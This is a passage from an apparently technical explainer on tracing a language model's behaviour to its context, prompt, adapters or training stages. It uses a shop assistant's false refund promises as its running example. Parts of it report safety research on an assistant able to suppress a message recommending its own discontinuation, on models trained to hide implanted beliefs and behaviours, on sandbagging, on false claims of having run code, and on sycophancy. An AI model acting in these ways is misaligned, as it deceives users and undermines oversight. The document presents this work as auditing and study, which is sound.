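Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a simpler procedure called ARC-JSD. It removes each sentence once, keeps all the others, and measures how far the model's predictions shift. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token, with M halfway between them, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵤ P(u) log₂[P(u)/M(u)] + ½ Σᵤ Q(u) log₂[Q(u)/M(u)].

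This is 0 when P and Q are identical and at most 1 bit. The score of sentence c adds up the divergences at every position t in the original reply:

S(c) = Σₜ JSD(Pₜ with the full context, Pₜ with c removed).

In one example, a model had to name the city where a grocery chain's parent company is based. One sentence in the context identified the parent company, and another placed it in Boise, Idaho. The two sentences scored 6.1 and 6.7, a desirable result because the answer needs both.

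ARC-JSD takes one run on the full context and one for each sentence. In Li and colleagues' three question sets, the average context had about 5, 51 and 94 sentences. ContextCite takes the same number of runs whatever the length, so ARC-JSD needs much less computation on short contexts, but ContextCite with 32 runs needs less on the longest ones. ContextCite's runs are also shorter because each leaves out about half the text.

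On the longest contexts, Li and colleagues report accuracy about 10.7% higher on average than that of earlier methods, including ContextCite. They count an attribution as accurate if the top-scoring sentence is the one the dataset marks as containing the answer. However, a sentence that supports an answer may not have caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding supporting sentences corroborative attribution and finding causes contributive attribution. The two usually identify the same sentence when a model answers a factual question correctly. They may differ when a model falsely promises a refund, because the promise could come from a misread sentence about exchanges that no annotator would mark as support.

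The divergence also has no sign. Suppose a line in the system prompt told the assistant to check the date of purchase and made the promise less likely. Deleting that line would shift the predictions a lot, so the line would get a high score and look like a cause of the promise. ContextCite would give it a negative weight.

ARC-JSD can also underrate repeated evidence. If the outdated page states the old terms twice, removing either statement may change very little, so both get a low score. ContextCite handles this better because its random removals sometimes take out both statements. Li and colleagues suggest flagging a reply as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model must have answered from its weights or the passages were irrelevant, but a context full of duplicates could trigger the same flag.

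### When the weights hold the same information

The shop has a similar repetition, because the outdated page contains the same terms that the adapter learned from old chats. Trinh and colleagues recreated this situation with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They trained a LoRA adapter on one set of documents, then gave each question a context of six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the adapter had never seen. They ran ContextCite and three other attribution methods on the models with and without this training.

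The three methods that rely on the reply's probability tended to give passages lower scores after the training. The ranking of passages also changed. Agreement between the original and tuned models' rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages the training had covered, and were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

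Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful. But a low score still correctly indicates that deleting the passage would change very little with this adapter. The mistake is to infer that the passage is irrelevant, or that it would have no effect on a model without the adapter. The guessing test seems less damaging, because its labels record whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model used what it had learned from it.

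In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) train a probe to predict whether a model recalled an answer or read it in the text it was given. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. They needed training answers whose source they knew, so they first asked each model about names from Wikipedia passages without showing it the passages. They then deleted the names the model knew from the passages, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them.

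Their main probe averages the hidden states h₁, h₂, … of the model's layers, using weights α that it learns, and computes

P(recalled from the weights) = σ(w·Σₗ αₗhₗ + b),

where σ is the logistic function. They measured its success by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, averages the two classes and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the first token of the answer and up to 0.96 when it read the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave away some of the labels but far from all.

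The probe can supplement an ablation when both the passage and the model's weights contain the answer. Removing the passage then changes nothing, because the model can produce the answer from its weights. In such cases the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. If that is right, models usually take the answer from the passage even when they could produce it without the passage, and an ablation would wrongly suggest that the passage was not used. In the shop's case, the probe might show that the assistant was using the outdated page even though the adapter would have produced the same promise without it.

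No independent record exists of what the models did in those cases, so nobody can check the 87.1% directly. The probe also shows only that the hidden states carry information about the source, not that the answer depended on that information. When Brink and colleagues placed the right answer in an unrelated passage as a decoy, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance.

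Even a perfect probe of this kind would leave much of the shop's question unanswered. It groups the adapter, preference training and pretraining together as "weights", and it does not identify which sentence in the context was responsible. Brink and colleagues warn that it performs poorly when an answer contains no clear name to locate. It also covers only where facts come from, but retrieved text can change behaviour in other ways, for example by weakening refusals.

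### Thirty-two versions of an agent

Researchers measure how a prompt changes the rate of a behaviour by generating fresh replies under each version and scoring them. Liu did this for an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The study tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of text in the agent's prompt. Four are instructions to plan, to keep notes (memory), to reason in a set format and to reflect after each step. The fifth, tool use, describes the search commands and the command for submitting an answer.

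The main experiment tested a Llama-3.1-8B agent on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tool use alone and 0.210 with all five components. The Shapley values in the table below are Liu's. The counts come from comparing the published scores with and without each component, for all 16 combinations of the other four.

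| Component | Shapley value | Times it raised the score | Times it lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | 16 | 0 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | 11 | 5 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | 10 | 5 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 3 | 13 |
| Planning | −0.029 | 1 | 15 |

Tool use matters most, though partly for a dull reason: without that block, the agent has no instructions for submitting an answer.

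Liu draws two conclusions that seem to conflict. The first is that the components' effects are primarily additive. A formula that adds up one effect per component accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores (R² = 0.916). Adding a term for every pair of components raises R² only to 0.937 and makes the formula worse at predicting scores left out of the fit. The second is that a component's effect can change sign depending on which other components are present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection.

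Smaller effects can change sign even though R² is 0.916 over all 32 agents, because tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation in Liu's published scores. Among the 16 agents that have tool use, an additive formula for the other four components accounts for only 37% of the variation.

However, noise could also produce most of the sign changes. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of agents' stored memories, points out that the chance of seeing both signs grows with the number of comparisons. If a component had no effect and noise pushed each of the 16 comparisons up or down at random, all 16 would have the same sign only about once in 33,000 experiments.

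Liu reran some configurations with ten random seeds, and each configuration's scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.04. The scores of the agents with tool use differ from the additive formula's predictions by about the same amount. Some of the variation between seeds would cancel if a given seed raised or lowered every configuration's score together, but the one comparison that Liu reports in enough detail shows little sign of that.

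The ten-seed reruns also shrink the most striking example. Structured reasoning now lowers the score of tool use alone by 0.018 instead of 0.068. The score for tool use, planning, reflection and structured reasoning together falls from 0.254 to 0.170. If the same combination without structured reasoning stayed at its original 0.160, the gain from structured reasoning would shrink from 0.094 to 0.010. A smaller reversal may be real. In the reruns, structured reasoning adds 0.027 to the score of tool use with reflection and subtracts 0.041 from the score of tool use with planning, both a little over twice their standard errors. But that pair was found by searching the results, so it needs a new test.

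We can therefore be fairly confident that tool use helps this agent and planning hurts it, but it is much less clear whether structured reasoning and reflection change sign. The results also depend on details that an on/off factor does not capture. When Liu paraphrased the blocks, the rankings of six configurations under different wordings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49. On a set of mathematics problems, reflection had a Shapley value of 0.065 instead of 0.004.

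### Hunting for a behaviour and then explaining it

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features, each with between 2 and 8 possible values. A scenario that uses every value has about 7.4 million combinations, far too many to run, so they drew each feature's value at random and independently for every run. They collected 628,653 runs across 23 models and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

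Because the draws are independent, runs with and without a given feature differ in the other features only by chance. The researchers then fit their logistic regression, which adds the features' effects in log-odds and has a separate baseline for each combination of model and scenario.

A stated goal for the assistant and instructions about whether to act independently, both of which a deployer might easily write into a system prompt, were among the strongest influences on the rate of unsanctioned acts. A conflict between the assistant's goal and what people wanted also had a large effect, as did an explicit instruction to avoid acts that people would disapprove of. A stated goal or a goal conflict raised the rate in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Whether the act would have achieved anything made little difference.

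An effect on the measured rate still needs interpreting. Goal conflict had very large effects on some recent Claude models in a scenario where the unsanctioned act was failing to send an email that the user had asked for. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, so the conflict changed their behaviour, but perhaps for a harmless reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about circular analysis, a particular danger when a behaviour is rare. Their first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned acts, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Suppose researchers start with a scenario that threatens to shut the model down and rewrite it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. This would not show that the model was protecting itself, because the researchers chose that version for the misbehaviour it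 produced, and almost any change to it would probably have lowered the rate.

Chance alone can make the outdated page look responsible for the forbidden promises. If the shop tries 20 wordings of its prompt, runs each 20 times, and every wording has a true rate of forbidden promises of 5%, there is a 79% chance that at least one wording will show a rate of 15% or more. If the shop then picks that wording, deletes the page and reruns the prompt, the rate will probably fall back towards 5% even if the page had no effect.

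Rerunning the chosen version before changing anything would correct for this kind of luck. It would not help if the version really does produce the behaviour, but only through a fragile combination of details. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to limit both problems by testing their revisions on randomly chosen feature settings and models, instead of on the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour. They think this protects their comparisons between features, but they are less sure that the results carry over to ordinary use, since they still designed the scenarios to elicit misbehaviour. An investigator who starts from a customer's complaint has a similar problem, because they are looking at that conversation only because the customer complained about it.

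### Testing a fraction of the combinations

With few enough options, researchers can still test every combination. Ran, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge*, tested all 96 combinations of the settings they were considering for a question-answering system with retrieval. The method of expanding the user's question before the search had by far the largest effect, and not expanding it worked best. The prompt for writing the final answer had no detectable effect. Neither the retrieval method nor the prompt for generating search queries had a detectable effect by itself, but the two interacted (p = 0.03). With a dozen or more effects under test, one such result could easily be chance.

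The number of combinations doubles with every on/off factor, so testing every combination of ten factors takes 1,024 configurations. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset. For the shop, this could be the eight configurations in which an even number of the four interventions are on (the prompt line P, the outdated page R, the adapter A and the preference training D).

| Interventions on | Rate of forbidden promises (%) |
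|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| P and R | 10 |
| P and A | 35 |
| P and D | 3 |
| R and A | 29 |
| R and D | 5 |
| A and D | 2 |
| All four | 42 |

The average rate is 22.5% in the four configurations with the prompt line and 9.5% in the four without it. The difference of 13 points exactly matches the main effect from the full table. The same calculation on these eight configurations, half of the full table, also recovers the other main effects, which are 11 points for the page, 22 for the adapter and −6 for preference training.

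With half the configurations missing, some interactions can't be separated. In the eight that were run, the prompt line (P) and the page (R) are in the same state (both on or both off) exactly when the adapter (A) and preference training (D) are in the same state. The interaction between P and R is therefore calculated from the same rates, in the same way, as the interaction between A and D, and both come out at −8 points. The full table shows that this effect is entirely due to the interaction between A and D, but the eight runs alone are not enough to determine that.

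Statisticians call two such effects aliases of each other. Main effects have aliases too. The prompt line's main effect is an alias of the three-way interaction of the page, the adapter and preference training. The eight runs gave the right answers only because the invented table has no three-way interactions. Investigators usually choose a fraction whose aliases are interactions they expect to be small, and run more configurations if a result is ambiguous.

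Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, ran into these limits with a real retrieval system. It had eight stages with two to five options each, for 30,720 combinations in all, and testing every one would have cost roughly $600,000 in language model fees. They planned 242 runs using a D-optimal design, in which a program searches for the set of runs that makes the estimated effects as precise as possible overall. They carried out only 167, mostly because they dropped an option that had seemed to make no difference when tested by itself. Estimating all the pairwise interactions would have required 232 parameters, too many for 167 runs to support.

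They could still check whether separate gains add up. For the three changes that most improved the search results when tested individually, the predicted combined improvement was 47%, but a system with all three improved by only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the improvement fell short of the prediction by between 7% and 72%, with a median of 41%. Gains in faithfulness (how well an answer sticks to the retrieved documents) came much closer to adding up. A deployer who tests changes one at a time may therefore predict their combined effect well on one measure and badly on another.

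### Separating changes that arrived together

Often nobody planned an experiment at all. The shop may have updated its prompt and its retrieval system on the same day, and seen the rate of forbidden promises change. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for splitting the effect of such a bundle. Let μ(d, r) be the average result with component d and component r, where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new. Then

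μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing d when r is new, and the second is the effect of changing r when d is old. This takes only one run besides those of the old and new systems, but the split depends on which extra run the investigator chooses. Suppose the shop removed its prompt line and its adapter together, and the rate fell from 42% to 5%. If the extra run removes only the line, the line accounts for 23 of the 37 points. If it removes only the adapter, the line accounts for 3. Doing both runs shows how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

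Some splits are meaningless because one change can't work without the other. Suppose the shop adds an instruction about how to use policy pages and, at the same time, installs a search system that finds those pages for the first time. If the instruction is tested with the old search system, it will have no effect because there are no policy pages to apply it to, and the whole change will be credited to the new search system.

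Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, avoided such bundles by changing one thing at a time. They studied agents that have a long-term memory and may act on a record that is no longer valid, such as a plan the user has cancelled. The shop's outdated page is a similar record. Before retrieving anything, the agents had to judge whether the memory held such a record, using only an index that lists the types of information in the memory and how many records are active, replaced, cancelled or expired. To measure the index's effect, Mullick and Tüzün compared a prompt that contained only the question with one that added only the index.

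One experiment paired each of 148 questions with three versions of the same memory that differed in a single item, so the wording of the question could not give away the answer. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to a case with an invalid record than to one without, so guessing would score 0.50. A model that saw only the question could do no better than guessing. With the index, the five models scored between 0.76 and 0.85.

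Mullick and Tüzün then changed details of the index itself. When they moved the telltale count of invalid records to the wrong version of the memory, the scores of the three stronger models fell by 0.28 to 0.33. The scores of two smaller models showed no reliable change, and deleting every count had almost no effect on them either. Only the stronger models were using the counts, although all five had the same index.

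## Comparing a tuned model with the model it was made from

Mullick and Tüzün found that the same index affected different models differently, so explaining a reply requires examining the weights as well as the text. To study the weights, an investigator can reverse the method of a prompt experiment by giving the same text to the tuned model and the model it came from, then comparing their probabilities.

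### The reward implied by a pair of models

For preference training, a short derivation shows what the difference between the two models means. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the reference model, the copy from which training starts. The developer wants answers with a high reward r(x, y) but usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the reference. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

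Σ π(y | x) {r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]},

summed over all possible answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

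r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective gives −β times the KL divergence of π from π*, plus β log Z(x), which training can't change. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* maximizes the objective.

An investigator can also use the reward equation to work backwards from the two models to the reward that would account for the change. This reward is β times the log of the ratio of their probabilities, plus the constant β log Z(x). As *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes, the constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. It does not cancel across different questions, so a promise about shoes can have a higher log ratio than a promise about electronics without having had a higher reward.

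Suppose the shop's assistant could only promise a refund or refuse one, and the reference model promised 2% of the time. If promises earn 0.2 more reward than refusals and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a promise by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the rate to 13%, so the model still usually refuses even though training favoured promises. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the derivation of DPO does not account for such cases, because it assumes that the answer people prefer will also be the more likely one after ideal training.

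The implied reward describes how training changed the model, which can differ from what the judges wanted. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is the optimum for some reward, so the formula gives an answer even for an adapter that nobody trained on preferences. Where the developer did use DPO, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that the method finds the closest reward the model can express, giving more weight to comparisons that are common in the data. That reward can rank two answers in the opposite order to the true reward. A high implied reward for refund promises is therefore evidence that training moved the model towards making them, but not that anyone rated them highly.

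All of this requires the reference model. *Reward Auditor* reports that when the reference model is unavailable, it is usually assumed to give every answer a probability of 1. The score then depends only on the tuned model, so it cannot separate what tuning added from what pretraining had already made likely.

### Moving the difference to another model

Mitchell and colleagues (2023) treated the log ratio as a separable part of the model, which they called the "behavior delta". For any tuned model,

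log π(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

By definition, a tuned model's log-probabilities equal those of the original model plus the difference between the two. Emulated fine-tuning tests whether that difference still works when it is added to a different model. The method subtracts the log-probabilities of the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from those of its chat-tuned version, then adds the result to the log-probabilities of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. It rescales the probabilities at every token because the normalising constant over all possible answers, Z, cannot be computed.

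They repeated this with three model families and two sets of 256 prompts, using GPT-4 to grade the answers. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the large base model with the small model's delta scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. Adding a large model's delta to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. These results support the common view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and much of its manner of answering from tuning, although GPT-4 and human checkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error.

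The delta therefore partly transfers to other models. The hybrid still fell short of the real large tuned model, perhaps partly because of the token-by-token approximation. For the shop, the safest use of the delta is to describe how one pair of models differs.

### Scoring a recorded reply

The log ratio of the probabilities two models give a reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) shows for DPO's implied reward. An investigator can therefore score a recorded reply under each configuration, as ContextCite does with edited contexts, and find the tokens to which the configurations give different probabilities.

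*H²SD* (2026) uses this to isolate the effect of an instruction. A frozen model scores the same tokens with and without an instruction to rephrase, and the difference in each token's log-probability is the instruction's effect on that token. Repeating this comparison with an adapter on and off takes four runs. Suppose a forbidden promise begins with "Yes", and the four runs give that token these invented log-probabilities, with probabilities in brackets. "Context" means the prompt line and the outdated page together.

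| | Adapter off | Adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| Context removed | −5.0 (0.7%) | −2.9 (5.5%) |
| Context in place | −3.2 (4.1%) | −0.4 (67%) |

Together, the context and the adapter raise the log-probability of "Yes" by 4.6. If the context is added first, it contributes 1.8 and the adapter contributes 2.8. If the adapter is added first, it contributes 2.1 and the context contributes 2.5. Each contributes 0.7 more when added second, and this difference is their interaction (−0.4 + 3.2 + 2.9 − 5.0 = 0.7). Without it, the probability of "Yes" would have risen to 33%, about half its actual value. Splitting the interaction equally gives Shapley values of 2.15 for the context and 2.45 for the adapter.

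The interaction depends on the scale here, as it did for rates. In log-odds, the same four numbers give an interaction of 1.7. Log-probabilities have the advantage that the effects and interactions at individual tokens add up to those for the whole reply.

These scores can mislead because they tend to make tuning look responsible for whatever the tuned model wrote, including harmless replies. The average log ratio of tuned to untuned probability can't be negative over all the replies that the tuned model writes, because it is the KL divergence between the two models, and it can't be positive over replies that the untuned model writes.

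Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the pattern in real data in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a small model on mathematics by having a larger one score each token it wrote, then rescored 1.84 million tokens with the checkpoints from before and after training. Training tended to make the original model's tokens less likely, while the trained model's tokens included a tail of large increases in likelihood. The shop should therefore compare the adapter's score on a forbidden promise with its scores on ordinary replies from the same assistant, since a total of 2.8 means little if a reply about delivery times typically scores 3.

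### A fixed reply and a fresh one

Most tokens in a reply contribute almost nothing to the score. In Shao and colleagues' data, only 7.1% of the original model's tokens and 8.5% of the trained model's shifted by more than 1 in log-probability. For example, once the assistant has written "Yes, we can", the word "refund" may be likely under every configuration. Nearly all of the score will then come from "Yes", even though the customer's complaint is about the refund.

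*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines how much those few tokens matter. It compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics solutions written by the trained versions, the trained and base models made nearly identical predictions at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

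They then generated new solutions, swapping tokens between the models during generation. When the base model wrote most of a solution, substituting a small fraction of tokens chosen by the trained model gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions lowered performance to the base level. Scoring a finished solution can show where the models disagree, but not what would have followed a different choice, because each token is scored given the earlier tokens already in that solution.

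Counting forbidden promises in newly generated replies takes many runs, and a reply with a probability of one in a million may never recur. Scoring gives an exact probability for even the rarest reply, but only for that exact wording. ContextCite has the same weakness.

The shop can combine the two methods. It scores the recorded promise to find the few tokens that the configurations score differently, then has each configuration write many continuations from just before the decisive token and counts how many contain the promise. It should also generate some replies from the beginning, since a configuration that rarely reaches that point will rarely make the promise.

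### Finding out what tuning changed

An investigator can use scoring only if there is a reply to score. Sometimes the investigator has only the two models, perhaps because the contractor has lost the old chats, and wants to know what the tuning was about. Several methods look for general differences between them, often using text unrelated to the tuning.

The simplest method compares the two models' hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of web text. The researchers subtracted the original model's middle-layer hidden states from the tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position. They translated these averages into the words they most resembled. They also added them to the tuned model's hidden states while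 it wrote, to exaggerate whatever the tuning had changed. For a model tuned on false facts about baking, the averages translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them made the model write recipes when asked for a joke.

The test set had 33 models tuned on narrow material, such as false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. An AI agent that saw the differences and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences got a high grade on the details of the tuning for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

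The trace was unusually easy to detect in these models. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent baking weakly on every input because every training document was about baking. Adding one ordinary document for every ten tuning documents greatly weakened the trace, and broad chat tuning left little or none. An adapter trained only on old support chats would probably leave a clear trace, while the developer's preference training might leave none.

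A narrow adapter can also hide other changes. When Minder and colleagues compared the final model with the base model, a difference that includes chat tuning, the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. If the shop compares its assistant with the original base model and refunds are the only subject it finds, preference training may still have changed the model.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits instead of hidden states. At each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 samples of ordinary text, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits the tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on the lists most often. This worked better than the hidden-state method at every tested mixture of ordinary and tuning text, including two parts ordinary to one part tuning.

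Kocher and colleagues also tried a model that earlier researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. In a single pass, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. However, they already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would see "Kotlin" and not know that the belief concerned a particular feature of Kotlin code. The results also depended on the choice of text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual samples. Similarly, a test on ordinary text may not reveal a tuned behaviour that appears only under some prompts.

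*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) amplifies the logit difference while the model writes from deliberately vague openings, with the aim of recovering statements as well as topics. This method recovered implanted facts in cases where the hidden-state method described the subject only vaguely.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe how tuning had changed it. They made hundreds of tuned versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single additional adapter so that any version with it attached would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached this adapter to models it had not been trained on.

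AuditBench is a set of 56 models that were given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess them. An investigating agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right, which happened 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The 59% can't be compared directly with Minder and colleagues' 91%, because most of their models weren't trained to conceal anything and their agent had to identify only the broad subject. The model with 52 false beliefs allows a rougher comparison. It stated 16 of them outright with the introspection adapter and 2 without it, and stating a belief outright is a stricter test than producing a related word.

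False reports are common. Shenoy and colleagues tested for sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that did it, but also in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not. Even a true report doesn't show that the latest tuning was the source. In two tests, the adapter sometimes elicited a behaviour that the underlying model already had. The shop would need to ask the same questions with its own adapter removed and see which reports disappeared.

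Even a difference in internal features may come from the text instead of the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes this problem. One remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it on the base model, then adapt it first to the base model running on the tuning data, next to the tuned model running on the original data, and finally to the tuned model running on the tuning data. Changing the text and the weights separately helps show which one altered a feature.

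### Switching off part of an adapter

An adapter is spread over many layers, and a server that keeps it unmerged can switch off some layers and leave the rest. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025, revised 2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, did this with adapters they had trained by DPO on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).

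Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. The adapters lowered it to about 0.675 for Qwen and 0.653 for Llama on held-out comparisons. Chen and colleagues then kept the adapters in only one third of the layers at a time, or removed them from only one third. The "kept alone" columns show the share of the improvement that remained, as they reported it, and the "removed" columns show the share lost, calculated from their published losses.

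| Third of the layers | Qwen, kept alone | Qwen, removed | Llama, kept alone | Llama, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.157 | −0.03 | 0.497 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.765 | 0.69 | 0.645 | 0.39 |
| Deep | 0.291 | 0.21 | 0.127 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.21 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 0.71 |

The middle third matters most by either measure. In Llama, keeping only the middle third preserves 65% of the improvement, but removing it loses only 39%. The "kept alone" shares add up to more than 1 and the "removed" shares to less than 1, the opposite of the pattern in the shop's table of rates, where the interventions mostly amplified one another. Here the thirds' contributions seem to overlap, so each can partly compensate for a missing one. Several of the smaller removal effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

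The loss was measured on fixed answers, and the results differed when the models generated new ones. Removing the middle third of the adapter made no clear difference to how another AI model rated the replies, for either Qwen or Llama. Removing Llama's shallow third lowered the rating by 0.45 on a five-point scale, although its effect on the loss was uncertain. The exact choice of layers also mattered. Removing layers 9 to 19 of Llama's adapter lowered the rating by 0.26, while removing the middle third, layers 11 to 21, lowered it by only 0.03. These results come from one trained adapter per model, so it would be rash to conclude that preferences are stored in the middle layers.

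### What tuning taught and what it contributed

The hidden-state, logit and introspection methods look for what tuning taught a model. Scoring and ablation measure what tuning contributed to an output, which can differ from what it taught. The shop's adapter may have taught the assistant the old refund terms yet contributed little to a reply that copies them from the outdated page. It may also contribute to a behaviour it didn't teach. The assistant still makes forbidden promises 8% of the time without the adapter, so the adapter strengthened a behaviour that was already there.

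The formula for π* suggests that training usually strengthens existing behaviour, because it multiplies the probabilities the reference model already had. The Qwen team likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens the base model already considered plausible. But the difference between strengthening a behaviour and teaching a new one is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. Training that raises a reply's probability from one in a billion to one in ten has, in any useful sense, taught the model that reply.

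Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test for behaviours that ordinary prompting fails to reveal. They train a model on examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of an adapter's weights, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the adapter's weights were trained, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

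The shop could try this on the model without its adapter, training it on examples of the forbidden promises and, for comparison, on examples of an unrelated bad habit. If the model learned the promises much faster, the contractor's old chats probably strengthened an existing tendency, although the promises might just be easier to learn. The difference in speed disappears when training updates too many of the weights, and the model learns nothing when it updates too few. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

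## Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

Kane and colleagues' test covers a single round of tuning. Most deployed models have gone through several, so an investigator may also want to know which round produced a behaviour.

The easiest first step is to measure the behaviour at every saved checkpoint. Blank, Ying and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They took 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly and objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate then stayed about the same through the final reinforcement learning.

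The increase depended on the data used for DPO. For about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the rate reached 35%. When they reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. In another model, Tülu 3, DPO on different data slightly lowered the rate.

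*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and found that supervised fine-tuning did most to set them, often early in the stage. Standard preference training usually changed the stances little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference training did change them when the researchers built data in which the two answers expressed clearly different values. Attributing a behaviour to "preference training" is therefore too vague, because the effect depends on which answers the developer compared.

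Comparing checkpoints shows how the behaviour changed during each stage. It doesn't show how the finished model would behave if a stage had been skipped, because the later stages started from the weights it produced.

### Subtracting a stage and skipping it

Suppose a stage of training changed the weights from θ₁ to θ₂, and later training changed them to θ₃. An investigator could subtract the stage's change from the finished model, which gives θ₃ − (θ₂ − θ₁). The result usually differs from that of skipping the stage and running the later training from θ₁.

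Consider a model with a single weight. The stage moves it from 0 to 4, and later training moves it halfway from wherever it starts towards 5, so it ends at 4.5. Subtracting the stage's change leaves 0.5, which attributes 4 of the final 4.5 to the stage. If the stage had been skipped, later training would have moved the weight from 0 to 2.5, so the stage added only 2 to the final value. Subtraction overstates the stage's effect because it keeps the later training's correction at 0.5, which was that small only because the stage had already moved the weight close to 5.

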